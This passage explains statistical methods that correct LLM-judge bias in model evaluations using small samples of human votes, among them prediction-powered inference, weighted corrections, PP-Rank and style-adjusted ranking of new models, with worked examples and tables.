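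A judge with a high agreement rate can still rank models in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that matches the truth 85% of the time can overrate one model by 15 percentage points and underrate another by 15, so only a difference of more than 30 points guarantees the right order. Real judges usually do better than this worst case. But when Llama 3 70B marked ten leading models on a set of multiple-choice questions, on which it was 79% accurate, many of the models changed places in the ranking.

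### Correcting a judge with a few human votes

A small sample of human votes can reveal how far a judge's win rates are off. Dorner and colleagues describe a method called *prediction-powered inference*, which in its simplest form is

corrected win rate = judge's rate on many comparisons + (human rate − judge's rate on the human sample)

Suppose an LLM judge gives a chatbot a 60% win rate over 10,000 comparisons. People and the LLM both judge another 400, and the chatbot wins 54% of these according to people and 61% according to the LLM. The LLM's figure is seven points too high, so subtracting seven points from the original 60% gives a corrected win rate of 53%.

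The correction also adds noise, because the seven-point bias is itself an estimate from 400 votes. An improved version gives the judge only partial weight:

corrected win rate = human rate + weight × (judge's rate on many comparisons − judge's rate on the human sample)

If the judge and the voters agree on 80% of the 400 comparisons, the best weight is about 0.59.

| Method | Estimated win rate | 95% margin |
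|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60% | ±1.0 |
| 400 human votes alone | 54% | ±4.9 |
| Simple correction | 53% | ±4.4 |
| Weighted correction | 53.4% | ±4.0 |

The LLM judge alone gives an estimate with the narrowest margin of error, but the estimate is wrong. The weighted correction is about as precise as 610 human votes, so the 10,000 LLM verdicts save the developer from collecting roughly 210 human votes.

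More LLM verdicts would hardly help. However many the developer collects, the correction can multiply the value of the human sample by at most

1 / (1 − correlation²)

where the correlation is between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that this factor is at most two if the judge's agreement with the human labels is no higher than the evaluated model's own score. In their tests it was often well below two, and it exceeded two only when strong judges marked much weaker models. Judges that reported probabilities instead of plain verdicts did slightly better.

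For verdicts of correct or incorrect, Lee and colleagues instead estimate how often the judge accepts correct and incorrect answers:

true share correct = (pass rate − wrong answers accepted) / (correct answers accepted − wrong answers accepted)

In the example of the confident model, this gives (65% − 40%) / (90% − 40%) = 50%, which is right. But the developer needs human labels for each model because the judge's error rates differ between them. The correction can also be less precise than using the human labels alone. For a judge that accepts 90% of correct and 30% of incorrect answers, 200 labels split evenly between correct and incorrect answers give a margin of about ±9 points at a true share of 50%, even with unlimited LLM verdicts. Without the judge, the same 200 labels would give ±7 points.

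Sargent and colleagues extend the weighted correction to Bradley-Terry rankings. Their method, PP-Rank, also gives more weight to votes on rarely shown pairs, as Arena does. They ranked ten chatbots using 10,000 simulated human votes and an LLM judge's verdicts on another 30,000 prompts.

| | Human votes only | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error of ratings | 0.0112 | 0.0072 |
| Whole ranking exactly right | 29% of trials | 36% |

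The drop in squared error is equivalent to having about 1.55 times as many human votes, which is within the limit of two. Rankings from the judge alone were wrong and overconfident. For at least one pair of chatbots, the judge's 90% interval almost never contained the true gap.

A reward model supplied the "human" votes in this test, and it always gives the same verdict on the same two answers. Real voters are less predictable, so the judge's verdicts would probably reduce the number of human votes needed by less than they did here.

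A newly released model may have no human votes. Zhou and colleagues estimate each judge's sensitivity and style preferences from older models that people have already compared, then use these estimates to correct the judges' verdicts on the new model. They tested this on 20 models from Chatbot Arena, treating each in turn as new. On average, the method placed a model 0.55 ranks from its position in the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for the best alternative.

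Its 95% intervals were less reliable: they contained the human rating for only 14 of the 20 models, when we would expect about 19. Some of the misses are explained by the human ratings being estimates too. The method also assumes that the judge responds to a style in the new model as it did in older models, and that the measured features capture every aspect of style that sways the judge. A new model with an unfamiliar habit that the judge likes could still rank too high, and we could detect this only by collecting human votes on that model.
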